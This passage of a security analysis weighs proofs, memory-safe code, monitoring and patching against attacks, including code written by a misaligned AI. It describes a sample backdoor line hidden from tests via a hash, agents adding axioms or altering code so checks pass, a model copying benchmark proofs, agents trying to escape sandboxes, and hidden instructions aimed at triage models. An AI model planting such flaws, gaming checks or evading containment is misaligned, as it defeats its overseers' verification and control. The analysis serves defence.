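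Automated checks can find some mistakes in specifications. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that no program could satisfy a specification, or that several specifications contradict each other, and these proofs revealed errors that reviewers had missed. VeriContest includes examples of correct results that a good specification must accept and incorrect results that it must reject. Ye and colleagues concede that their method cannot show that a specification is complete or matches what people meant.

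Specifications require less human work than it may seem, for two reasons. First, people do not have to check every specification in a large proof. The xv6 proof contains one for each kernel function, but a wrong one would normally cause the final proof to fail, so readers can concentrate on the final theorem and the hardware model. Second, some useful properties are the same for every program. Dafny, for example, checks by default that indices stay within bounds. Defenders who mainly want to exclude memory errors therefore need to write very little specification, but for the web shop someone still has to state who may see which invoice.

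### Code from an author nobody trusts

Defenders may want the most capable AI available to write their secure code, but that AI could be misaligned. George Necula worked on a similar problem in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), where the author was an unknown person on a network. Suppose an operating system lets outsiders supply small programs that sort network packets. In Necula's scheme, it would proceed as follows:

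1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read the packet but write only to its own scratch memory.
2. The author sends the program together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The recipient's own software works out from the program and the policy a logical formula that, if true, guarantees the program is safe.
4. A small checker confirms that the proof establishes this formula.

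The program's author has to find the proof, which may be hard, but the recipient can check it quickly and doesn't need to know who the author is. If someone alters the program on the way, the formula usually changes and the proof no longer matches it. If the proof is still valid, the altered program also obeys the policy.

The same reasoning applies to an AI author. Suppose a misaligned model added this line at the end of `Largest`:

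```dafny
if a[0] == 7302958146620351187 { m := 0; }
```

Dafny would reject the function, because for such a list the result is smaller than the first element. Tests would almost certainly miss it, because random inputs hardly ever contain one exact 64-bit number. Some fuzzers can find the number from the comparison in the code, but the model could compare a cryptographic hash of the input instead, hiding the value even from someone who reads the line.

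A translation that only has to pass tests could therefore contain a planted flaw. But the Rust compiler already gives some of the protection of proof-carrying code. If the translation must be in safe Rust, the compiler checks its memory safety no matter who wrote it, so the model would need a bug in the compiler or a library to plant a memory error. The model could still plant a logic error, such as a permission check that accepts one secret name. Only a proof that the code meets a specification of the permissions would rule that out.

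Even then, the model could exploit anything the specification leaves open. It could make the program very slow for certain inputs, or have it leak a secret through its response times. The model would have far more freedom if it also wrote the specification. Kleppmann suggests that AI could translate between formal and ordinary language, and he considers the risk of losing details manageable. That seems right for honest mistakes, but a misaligned AI could choose which details to leave out. People should therefore settle the specification first and prevent the AI that writes the code from changing it.

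Agents have taken shortcuts without any sign of hostile aims. When one of Kaashoek and Zeldovich's agents could not verify a function, it changed the kernel's code and added an *axiom*, a statement the checker accepts without proof. These changes hid a bug the agent had not detected. Another agent's theorem about recovery after a crash was worthless because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. The agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full.

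In a trial for *SeVerus* (2026), a benchmark based on real Verus projects, GPT-6 Sol downloaded the original projects in 11 attempts and copied their proofs. Copying makes the benchmark's results unreliable, but a copied proof protects users as well as a new one. The danger comes from false axioms and altered specifications, many of which simple software can detect. Serbanuta and colleagues accept a proof only if the theorem is byte-for-byte identical to the original and the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

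### What still has to be trusted

These safeguards are of little use if the checker is wrong. A checker with a bug has f above zero, and a misaligned AI could use its many attempts to search for that bug. Kleppmann calls it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a small, verified checker. That is less true of Dafny and Verus, which depend on a large automatic solver. Serbanuta and colleagues point out that nobody can recheck a Verus result without Verus, whereas a Lean proof is a file that anyone can recheck, ideally with a separately written checker. Models first did well in Dafny, but the extra work in Lean seems worthwhile for code from an untrusted AI.

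A correct proof can also be about code other than the code that runs. Lean lets programmers attach a fast implementation to a mathematical function without proving that the two agree, so Ye and colleagues screen for this feature.

Compilers create the same problem less visibly. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained how a compiler could hide a back door that appears in no source code. He changed a C compiler to recognise the Unix login program and make it accept a secret password. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this change, so he added a second one, which made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes whenever someone compiled it. After compiling this version once, he could restore the original source, and the compiler would keep passing on the back door.

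A proof about the login program's source code would not detect this. Kaashoek and Zeldovich avoid the problem as the seL4 researchers did, by making the proof cover the compiled machine code. This required them to verify how the compiler divides by 360. It shifts the number by three bits, which divides it by 8, and then multiplies by a 64-bit constant, which has the effect of dividing by 45. This method is correct only when the number is a multiple of 360, and the proof shows that it always is at that point in the code.

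The checker is also a compiled program, so Thompson's attack could in principle compromise it. Defenders can make the attack much harder by checking the same proof with several checkers that different people wrote and built with different compilers.

Finally, the hardware must behave like its mathematical model. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the official model of RISC-V processors and found a mistake in it. In the model, one processor core could accidentally restore an entry in the table that controls access to memory after another core had cleared it. They also ran small programs on an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor, and confirmed that the model allowed every result they saw. Because these were tests rather than a proof, they could miss a difference between the hardware and the model that is rare or that a chip's designer hid on purpose.

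## How many real intrusions would safer code have stopped?

The usual argument for memory-safe languages and verified code starts from the finding that about 70% of serious vulnerabilities are memory errors. That figure is sound for the few large products it covers, but it counts flaws that developers fixed, most of which attackers never used. The benefit to defenders depends on how often memory errors play a part in actual break-ins.

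### Where the 70% comes from

In 2019 Matt Miller of Microsoft told the BlueHat IL security conference that memory errors caused most of the vulnerabilities the company fixed. Microsoft's *What if we could eliminate an entire class of vulnerabilities* (2019) put the share at about 70% of the CVEs the company assigned each year, across all severities.

The developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, got the same result from a narrower set of flaws. Chromium's *Memory safety* reports that 70% of 912 flaws were memory errors. The set covers flaws since 2015 that affected the browser's stable release and that developers rated high or critical. Half of the memory errors, about 320, were use-after-frees. Google's *An update on memory safety in Chrome* (2021) dates the finding to 2020.

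Both figures describe large products written mainly in C and C++. They don't apply to a web shop written in Java, and Android's share has fallen well below 70% since its developers changed languages. They also include every reported flaw, whether or not anyone attacked it. *Anatomy of the KEV catalog* (2026), an analysis by the security company Aviatrix, compares the 1,612 flaws on the official US list of those that attackers are known to have used with the 200,630 CVEs published since 2021, a ratio of 0.8%.

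### The share among flaws that attackers used

The US cybersecurity agency CISA maintains the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue and adds a flaw only after confirming that someone has exploited it. Aviatrix examined every entry up to 5 June 2026. Of the 1,236 entries with a recorded type of weakness, 379 (31%) were memory errors. Injection flaws came next at 22%, followed by login and access control faults at 13%.

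The other 376 entries had no recorded type. The share for the whole catalogue would be 24% if none of them were memory errors and 47% if all of them were. Aviatrix thinks the true figure is more likely above 31% than below, because the unclassified entries are mostly older flaws, which are more often memory errors.

The share may be lower among recent entries. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2026) ranks the weaknesses behind the catalogue's entries from June 2024 to June 2025. Command injection, where an outsider's text ends up in a command to the operating system, came first with 20 entries. Three kinds of memory error made the list: use-after-free (14), out-of-bounds write (12) and heap overflow (6). Together they account for about 18% of the 182 entries reported in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026). Counting memory errors outside the top ten would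 raise that figure.

Google's threat analysts track *zero-days*, a smaller and more dangerous group of flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is publicly available. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days in 2025 and attributed roughly 35% to memory errors.

| Flaws counted | Share that were memory errors |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's CVEs, 2019 | About 70% |
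| Serious Chromium flaws, 2015 to 2020 | About 70% |
| Zero-days exploited in 2025 | About 35% |
| CISA's catalogue to June 2026, classified entries | 31% |
| CISA's catalogue, June 2024 to June 2025 | 18% or more |

Attackers' choice of target explains part of the drop from 70%. Nearly half of the 2025 zero-days were in products for businesses, and about half of those were in security and networking equipment. Command injection was common there, while use-after-free remained a leading method against browsers and operating system kernels. Ease of exploitation probably explains some of the rest. According to Charrier and colleagues, injection and similar flaws often let an attacker run code reliably without a complex memory-corruption exploit. Aviatrix found that 94% of the catalogue's entries were rated easy to exploit.

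The labels themselves are uncertain. *They are not old bugs* (2026), by the IT consultancy Everywan, recounted the entries in the version of the catalogue that CISA released on 27 August 2026. The most common label was "improper input validation", with 118 of 1,510 classified entries. That label could fit a web form that passes text to a database or an image decoder that accepts a false length and writes past a buffer, so some memory errors are probably filed under it. The three most common memory labels together made up 18% of the classified entries, the same share as in MITRE's shorter period.

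### From exploited flaws to intrusions

Many intruders do not exploit a software flaw at all. They may use a stolen password, trick an employee, or come in through a supplier. Let e be the share of intrusions that begin with a software flaw, and m the share of exploited flaws that are memory errors. If the two are independent, the share of intrusions that begin with a memory error is

e × m.

Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) reports that exploiting a vulnerability was the most common way attackers got in, according to Verizon's 2026 survey of data breaches. If there were only four routes (vulnerabilities, stolen credentials, phishing and suppliers), the most common would account for at least 25% of intrusions. The table uses 25% and some higher values, with m at 31%.

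| Intrusions that begin with a software flaw (e) | Intrusions that begin with a memory error (e × m) |
|---|---|
| 25% | 8% |
| 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 19% |
| 100% | 31% |

Even if every intrusion began with a software flaw, memory-safe code would have blocked the initial entry in fewer than a third of them. With a more plausible value of e, the share is closer to a tenth. That is far below 70%, but still a large benefit for a single change.

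The estimate is rough because the two shares count different things. The catalogue counts each flaw once, whether attackers used it a single time or against thousands of victims. In 2025, for example, an extortion group stole data through Oracle's business software and then emailed executives at many organisations. Charrier and colleagues link that whole campaign to only two CVEs.

Attackers also use many flaws only after they are inside. About a quarter of the catalogue's entries need local access to the machine, and Aviatrix describes these as typically later steps in an attack. If memory errors are especially common among them, as the figures for kernels suggest, then fewer than 31% of the flaws used for entry are memory errors, and the table overstates the benefit of safe code. But an intruder who logs in with a stolen password may then need a kernel flaw to gain full control. Statistics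 on entry routes count that case under stolen credentials, although a memory-safe kernel might have stopped the attack partway. The product is therefore a rough upper limit on the intrusions that safe code would stop at entry, and it leaves out whatever else safe code would prevent.

Some exploitation also goes undetected. MITRE notes that attacks on login and permission checks can be hard to detect because the requests look legitimate. If the catalogue misses these attacks more often than it misses attacks on memory errors, the true value of m is lower.

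### Takeovers through memory-safe code

Two of the most serious flaws of recent years were in software written in memory-safe languages. One was Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021. It was in Log4j, a Java library that programs use to record events. A website might use it to log a strange user name that a visitor entered, for example. Log4j treated certain text in such a message as an instruction to look something up, and one kind of lookup could fetch code from a server named in the text and run it. Anyone who could get a program to log their text could take over the program without any invalid memory access.

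React2Shell was a flaw in React Server Components, part of a popular JavaScript toolkit for websites. HEAL Security lists it as a deserialisation flaw, disclosed on 3 December 2025 and rated 10 out of 10 for severity. Deserialisation turns received data back into the objects a program works with. If the program doesn't check the data properly, the sender can control what the program does next. Attackers needed no password to exploit React2Shell, and they used it to install cryptocurrency miners, among other things.

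A proof could have ruled out React2Shell. It would be enough to prove that the server runs only the functions its developer has made available to visitors. Code injection would violate that property, so by Chlipala's argument the proof would rule out every method of injecting code. But the proof would have to cover the toolkit and the JavaScript engine beneath it, which is far more code than anyone has verified for a web server.

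Whether verification would have stopped Log4Shell depends on who wrote the specification. "Write each message to the log and do nothing else" would have excluded the attack. But Log4j's developers had added lookups, the feature the attack exploited, on purpose, and might have included them in the specification. It would then have allowed a message to fetch and run any code, so the library could have passed its proof and still contained the vulnerability. The best hope is that someone who had to write the rule down precisely would have noticed the danger. Charrier and colleagues make the related point that vendors find design flaws harder to detect because the software is doing what its designers intended.

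### Memory errors underneath safe languages

PHP code cannot write past the end of a buffer, but the PHP runtime that executes it is written in C. IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* (2026) explains that two flaws in this runtime, together called PHP2Shell, let an outsider take control of a web server without a password. Website owners could not fix the flaws by changing their own code and had to install a new version of PHP, released on 21 October 2026.

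The head of Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, told Hindustan Times (*The internet is under attack, and we have very few answers*) that attempts to exploit the flaws had risen from thousands before the announcement to millions soon afterwards. Far fewer succeeded. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* (2026) reports 24 confirmed takeovers of Palo Alto Networks firewalls, whose management pages run on PHP. The attackers combined PHP2Shell with a flaw in the Linux kernel to gain full control.

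The Brotli flaw had the same structure. It was in a C library inside Node.js and .NET, which run programs written in safer languages. On 27 October, CISA listed it as exploited. When researchers reconstructed one attack in a laboratory, the last step failed in all 50 attempts, so the listing does not mean that takeovers were common.

A memory-safe runtime would have prevented these flaws or reduced them to crashes. An organisation cannot judge its exposure by the language its own staff write in, because programs that contain no C may still depend on a lot of it.

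The year in a CVE number is roughly when someone registered the flaw, which can be long after a programmer made the mistake. The PHP2Shell flaws, for example, have 2026 numbers but go back to a PHP version released more than a decade ago. Everywan found that 123 of the 201 entries CISA added to the catalogue between January and late August 2026 had a CVE number from the same year, and concluded that attackers mostly exploit new bugs. That count doesn't show how old the bugs are, so it is no evidence that old C code has become safe to leave alone.

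### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, most of it within 20 minutes. Geo News' *One hacked laptop, $6.3 billion gone* (2026) calls it the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. No published account attributes the theft to a memory error.

Delo's *Kako so iz kripto borze Binance ukradli 6,34 milijarde dolarjev?* (2026), an account in a Slovenian newspaper, traces the preparations for the theft back to June. An engineer trying to install an AI tool downloaded a version to which the attackers had added malicious code. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and cancelled the engineer's access, but the attackers had already learned which colleagues worked on the exchange's wallets. In September one of those colleagues received a fake job offer and, after two interviews, downloaded a programming exercise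 containing more malicious code. In October the attackers obtained more credentials, partly by misusing an internal AI tool. One credential let them install software on Binance's servers, which led them to the service that signs withdrawals.

Trail of Bits' *After Binance, check what your signing systems can approve* (2026) explains that the attackers never extracted a secret key, because they could get valid signatures through a server that had permission to request them. For one wallet, they also had the signing service sign a standing instruction that let their own code move money, including deposits that arrived after the first theft. The FBI attributed the attack to a North Korean group. Binance said that about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted.

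Rewriting the signing service in Rust would not have helped here, and neither would a proof if the specification required the service to sign every well-formed request from an authorised server. A stricter specification might have helped. Trail of Bits recommends that signing services refuse standing instructions for wallets that don't need them, and that a separate system enforce withdrawal limits. A limit of $100 million an hour, for example, would have capped losses in the first 20 minutes at $100 million. Most of that benefit would come from the limit itself. A proof would add assurance that no request could bypass it, provided the attackers could not use their stolen credentials to change the limit.

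| Case | Cause | Would memory safety have stopped it? | Could a proved specification have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log4Shell | Dangerous feature in a Java library | No | Yes, if it did not allow the feature |
| React2Shell | Excessive trust in received data | No | Yes, if the proof covered the toolkit and engine |
| PHP2Shell | Memory errors in the C runtime | Yes, in the runtime | Yes |
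| Binance | Deception and stolen credentials | No | Only by limiting what a valid request can do |

### Do memory errors matter more than their number?

A memory error in a web shop's server may let an attacker run any code with all the server's privileges, whereas a missing permission check may reveal invoices. Memory errors can also break the layers meant to contain other flaws. Chromium's designers assumed from the start that attackers would find memory errors in the browser, so they used sandboxes to limit the damage. By 2021, Google had written that these defences were reaching their limits.

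The zero-days of 2025 support the argument that counting each flaw once understates the value of removing memory errors from kernels, drivers and sandboxes. One escape from Chrome's sandbox used a use-after-free in the part of Android that runs apps, and two others used memory errors in graphics software. Another, on Windows, relied instead on a special value that the browser failed to check. According to Charrier and colleagues, all of the year's escapes went through the operating system or the hardware's own software, which still contain a lot of C and C++, rather than through a general weakness in the sandbox itself.

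However, attackers can switch methods when their preferred one stops working. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of zero-days in 2025, well below their level in 2021 and 2022, and Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that the browsers' defences work. But the total number of zero-days has stayed between 60 and 100 a year, while those in operating systems rose to 39 and those in business products to a record 43. Attackers seem to have moved to these other targets. They may also have become better at hiding attacks on browsers, which would make the decline look larger than it was.

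The effect of switching is easy to add to the estimate. If a share r of the attackers whom safe code blocks find another way into the same victim, the share of intrusions prevented falls to

e × m × (1−r).

With e at 40% and m at 31%, safe code prevents 12% of intrusions if no attackers switch to another route, 6% if half do, and about 1% if nine in ten do. The value of r depends mostly on the victim. An organisation with weak passwords and an exposed management page gives attackers plenty of other routes. One that has closed those routes gains much more from safe code, because each remaining way in takes the attacker time. For example, some attackers of mobile phones now have to combine three or more flaws to get the access they want.

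### Would an AI attacker choose the same methods?

All of these shares reflect the choices of attackers who were mostly human, short of time and inclined to pick easy flaws. Memory errors are often hard to exploit. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* (2026), which summarises reporting by WIRED, says people had identified some of the underlying PHP problems in 2024 but judged them too complex to exploit. Researchers at Calif built working exploits in early August 2026, using both AI tools and their own expertise. A researcher at Wiz, which found the flaws independently, said no attacker could have used the bug before, "at least, not a human one".

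Exploiting PHP2Shell also takes new work for each target, because the layout of memory depends on the version of PHP and the software around it. This extra work normally protects many potential victims. Hacktron found that the most capable AI models adapted an exploit to a new target within hours, while the openly available models it tested failed. Hacktron is a security vendor and tested only one exploit, but if AI systems remove much of the extra work, memory errors could make up a larger share of exploited flaws than the catalogue's 31%, and replacing C code would prevent more intrusions than the past figures imply.

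AI attackers can use the easy routes too. According to Hindustan Times, hackers used AI agents in an attack on 16 banks and investment companies in Korea, and large US banks warned in October 2026 that AI agents were operating inside customers' accounts. An agent logged in to an account uses access that the bank's software is supposed to grant, so it doesn't need a memory error. The credentials in the Binance theft also gave access that the software was supposed to grant.

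A misaligned AI might start inside the victim's network, already running on its developer's machines. In October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI moved the training of its most advanced models offline after agents in its security tests tried to escape their sandboxes. Statistics on how criminals enter companies are a poor guide to that situation. Containment depends instead on the kernel or hypervisor that encloses the AI, and on the credentials and network connections it can reach from inside. Memory-safe and verified code can strengthen the kernel or hypervisor, but a password left within reach or a connection left open by mistake would let the AI out even if the code had no flaws.

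## How quickly can monitoring and patching cover everything?

Monitoring can catch intruders whether they log in with a stolen password or exploit a memory error, and an organisation can add it without changing the software it runs. Patching removes known flaws from programs already in use. AI is speeding up both monitoring and patching, but also attacks.

### From an event to a response

Monitoring software on laptops and servers, called an endpoint detection and response (EDR) agent, records events such as a program starting or a file changing. Other sensors record network traffic, logins and activity in cloud accounts. These records go to a central store, where rules and statistical models search them. For example, a rule might raise an alert when a word processor opens a command window, and a model might raise one when an accountant downloads a thousand times as many files as usual.

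An analyst then decides which alerts are real, a step called triage. If one is, the team responds by disconnecting the machine, cancelling the stolen login and tracing where else the intruder went. Monitoring stops an intrusion only if every step works, so the chance d from the earlier model is a product:

d = P(sensor records it) × P(rule raises an alert) × P(analyst recognises it) × P(response comes in time),

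where each chance assumes that the steps before it worked. If each step works 90% of the time, monitoring stops only 66% of intrusions. To stop 90%, each step has to work about 97% of the time.

### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose an organisation records a billion events a day, and its rules wrongly flag one harmless event in a million. This gives

1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000

false alerts a day. At ten minutes each, they would keep about 21 people busy for a full working day. If a real intrusion adds ten alerts, only 1% of that day's alerts are real. The team could loosen its rules to get fewer false alerts, but then it would probably miss the intruders who take most care to look like ordinary users.

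AI can do much of the sorting. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), the company's monitoring service analyses 7 trillion events a day. Automated systems reduce these to 14 million leads a day and help analysts decide which to investigate. Customers receive about 36,000 notifications a year, or one for every 142,000 leads. Reviewing every lead by hand, at ten minutes each, would require a staff of about 290,000.

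These figures measure how much AI can reduce the volume, but not how many real intrusions it discards. Triage also can't catch intrusions that earlier steps missed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that when it let AI agents attack a copy of its own systems, a basic commercial alerting product flagged none of their activity. AISI also had a more advanced monitoring system, so the result shows only how little a basic product may notice.

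AI also creates new problems for triage. CrowdStrike now sees 2.5 times as many leads triggered by AI agents as by people. An intruder could also hide instructions in text that a triage model has to read, such as file names and log messages. In 2025 attackers inserted malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organisations, according to CrowdStrike (2026), although they aimed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency rather than to mislead a monitoring system.

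### How long intruders stay and how fast they spread

Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, found that intruders in its 2025 cases went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) thinks the overall rise reflects attackers' growing skill at avoiding detection. Organisations found the first evidence of a break-in themselves in 52% of cases. In most of the others an outsider told them, and in 14% of all cases the attackers did, usually to demand a ransom.

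Intruders need far less time to spread. CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the period between getting into one machine and moving to another. For criminal groups it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, down from about 48 the year before, and the fastest took 27 seconds. Some intruders specialise in getting in and then hand their access to another group. According to Kutscher, the median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

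Both companies sell protection against intruders, so they benefit from alarming figures. They also see only some intrusions. Mandiant's median probably understates how long intruders stay, because it leaves out intrusions that nobody has noticed yet.

If an analyst takes an hour to open an alert, the average criminal has already moved to another machine. Software could disconnect the first machine immediately, but then every false alert would interrupt someone's work. Even if AI triage removed 99% of the 1,000 false alerts a day, the organisation would still wrongly disconnect ten machines daily, possibly including the server that takes customers' orders.

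The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is planning a national system of defensive AI agents. According to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*, the agents will first look for vulnerabilities and threats, and later make repairs automatically. The NCSC expects them to detect and contain breaches only further in the future, so defenders can't yet rely on them to respond as fast as these breakout times require.

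### Machines that nobody watches

Many devices cannot run an EDR agent. Routers, firewalls and the gateways that let staff connect from home often have too little storage for extra security software. Intruders take advantage of this, and Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes a back door called BRICKSTORM that attackers install on such devices, where it stayed for 393 days on average. Organisations commonly keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they find the back door, they can no longer tell how the attackers got in. From a gateway, an intruder can also read passwords as they cross the network, without touching a monitored computer.

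Hypervisors are also hard to monitor, because their operating systems are often incompatible with EDR software. An intruder who controls the hypervisor can copy a virtual machine's disk and extract the organisation's password database from the copy, while the sensor inside the virtual machine records nothing. Industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps and production lines, usually can't run these sensors either, so defenders have to monitor the network traffic around them.

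A few such devices can limit what monitoring achieves overall. Suppose monitoring stops 99% of intrusions on 95% of an organisation's systems and none on the other 5%. If attackers choose systems at random, the share that gets through is

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 6%.

Improving the monitored systems from 99% to 99.9% would lower this only to 5.1%. Real attackers don't choose their targets at random, and CrowdStrike reports that 40% of the flaws that China-linked groups exploited in 2025 were in internet-facing devices of this kind. Mandiant recommends analysing the traffic to and from these devices and storing their logs centrally for longer. This helps detect what an intruder sends over the network, but not what they do on the device.

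### AI attacks on simulated networks

AISI tests how well AI models can attack simulated company networks, called "cyber ranges". One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, and a later version in six. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts.

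Both networks were small, and the model started with access to them. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI's warning that the model faced no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, built with help from the security company SpecterOps. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range's protections, including encrypted or signed internal traffic, endpoint protection and a separate workstation for administrators. AISI did not plant a route for the attacker. The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más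 difícil del Reino Unido*. To succeed, a model had to obtain the research network's administrator password in its scrambled form, which on Windows can often be used in place of the password.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

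All 12 runs succeeded, which implies with 95% confidence that the true success rate on this network is at least 78%. At the median cost, an attacker could attempt 10,000 networks of this kind for $1.7 million. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

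Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and an important Windows protection for stored passwords, and the software lacked the latest patches. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal servers from the start. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the models still had no login credentials but effectively began inside the network. A misaligned AI might begin there too.

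Most importantly for monitoring, no human or AI team responded to alerts, although software protected the individual machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, a senior NCSC official, as saying the results give no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Haigh also expects such attacks to be detectable, but detection helps only defenders who react in time.

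A team that works through its alerts day and night would have a fair chance of interrupting a 15-hour attack. Most organisations are much slower. Mandiant's median of 14 days is long enough for about 22 such attacks in a row. Haigh thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. According to Help Net Security, he expects openly available models to reach a similar level during 2027, and users could run those models without any developer's safeguards.

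### Finding and fixing flaws with AI

Defenders can use the same skills to find flaws first. Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a comparable model. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, has had one of the best results. LWN's *Firefox* (2026) reports that version 150 of the browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model had found. Version 148 fixed 22 found by an older model, Claude Opus 4.6.

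Mozilla's figures show that a well-staffed project can repair hundreds of flaws within a few weeks of learning about them. Readers of LWN, a news site for Linux developers, pointed out that Mozilla did not publish the number of false reports or compare the two models under the same conditions, so the figures don't establish that the new model was 12 times as good.

Other projects have fewer people. Daniel Stenberg and six other volunteers maintain curl, a data-transfer tool that many other programs use. They received 181 reports of bugs or vulnerabilities in 2025, roughly as many as in the previous two years combined, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Is Finding More Bugs Than Open-Source Teams Can Fight Off* (2026). For a long time, many AI-written reports were wrong, and maintainers wasted hours on them.

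By spring 2026, most of the reports reaching the Linux kernel's security team were correct. A team member wrote in a comment on LWN's *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026) that the team had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and now received five to ten a day. The volume had grown about 20-fold, and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

Repair is therefore the slower part of the work. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found when Anthropic published its results in April 2026. Mozilla's 271 flaws can't be compared with that figure, because Mozilla counted only flaws it had already fixed. AI can write patches too, but someone still has to confirm that each patch removes the flaw without breaking anything else.

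### From the fix to the user

A patch protects nobody until users install it. It can also help attackers at first, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. For flaws with a published working demonstration of an attack, 88% of the exploitation that CrowdStrike observed between January and June 2026 took place within 48 hours of the demonstration. Only 32% of UK businesses have a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Even a business that follows this policy could be exposed for another 12 days after those 48 hours.

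Sometimes the attack comes before the patch. Kutscher puts the mean time from a patch to the first exploitation at an estimated minus seven days, which means that attackers were on average a week ahead. This average covers only flaws that attackers used, and most flaws are never exploited. For a flaw with that head start, the period of exposure is

exposure = head start + installation delay.

An organisation that installs the patch after 14 days is exposed for 21 days. If it follows the NCSC's advice to fix flaws in "hours, not days" and installs the patch within six hours, it is still exposed for a little over seven days. Faster installation is worthwhile, but only earlier discovery by defenders can remove the remaining exposure.

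Patching also leaves other routes open, since software flaws were the way in for only 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated.

### Will the flaws run out?

Mozilla is optimistic about the long run. LWN quotes it as arguing that attackers benefit when expert humans can find flaws that machines can't. An attacker can then spend months of expensive work on finding a single flaw, while a defender can't search everywhere with the same care. If machines can find everything that humans can, discovery becomes cheap for both sides and attackers lose this advantage. Mozilla also reports that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw the model found, and expects this to remain true because people designed Firefox so that other people could understand it.

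The security researcher Thomas Ptacek is more worried about the near future. In the blog post that LWN quotes, he expects projects to face a steady stream of serious flaws, each with a working exploit, and doubts that they can keep up. He also doubts that several layers of sandboxes and kernels will hold off AI agents, since each layer is another version of the same problem. He doesn't think keeping source code secret will help either, because agents can work from the compiled program.

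Both could be right, at different times. The hypothetical project from earlier has 250 hidden flaws and gains 100 a year, and each takes 2.5 years on average to find. If AI reduces that average to three months, reports first jump from 100 to 1,000 a year, which is Ptacek's flood. If the developers fix each flaw as soon as it is reported, about 29 remain hidden after a year, and the number settles at 25. Reports fall back to about 100 a year. But if the developers can fix only 200 flaws a year, the list of known but unfixed flaws grows to about 145 in the first six or seven months. It then shrinks, but the developers don't clear it until early in the third year, and attackers may find some of the same flaws in the meantime.

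Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) made the more general argument mentioned in the first section, that rising investment on both sides helps the attacker first and the defender later. A simple calculation shows why. Let a program have n flaws, and let each side independently find a share f of them. The defender fixes everything it finds, so the attacker can use only flaws that it alone has found:

usable flaws = n·f·(1−f).

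| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 |

Until each side finds half of the flaws, more searching by both leaves the attacker with more flaws to exploit. Beyond that point, the defender has already fixed most of the flaws the attacker finds.

The argument depends on both sides searching equally well. If the attacker finds 90% of the flaws and the defender only 50%, the attacker has 45 usable flaws instead of nine. A browser maker with early access to the best model may well be ahead of attackers, but a volunteer who maintains a small library in their spare time probably isn't.

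It also assumes that the program stays the same, but real programs usually change. Developers can reduce this problem by having AI check each change before release, and the kernel's memory-management developers have discussed requiring such a check.

Better models can find more flaws to patch even if the code doesn't change. A project that has fixed 99% of the flaws one model can find may have fixed a much smaller share of those the next model can find. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested models on current commercial software and hardware in which nobody had planted a flaw. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 63% of the easy tasks, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Mozilla's 271 fixes therefore don't show how many flaws remain, because models can't report the flaws they miss.

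Duplicate reports give a rough way to estimate the remainder. If two independent searches find n₁ and n₂ flaws, and m of these are the same, the total number is about

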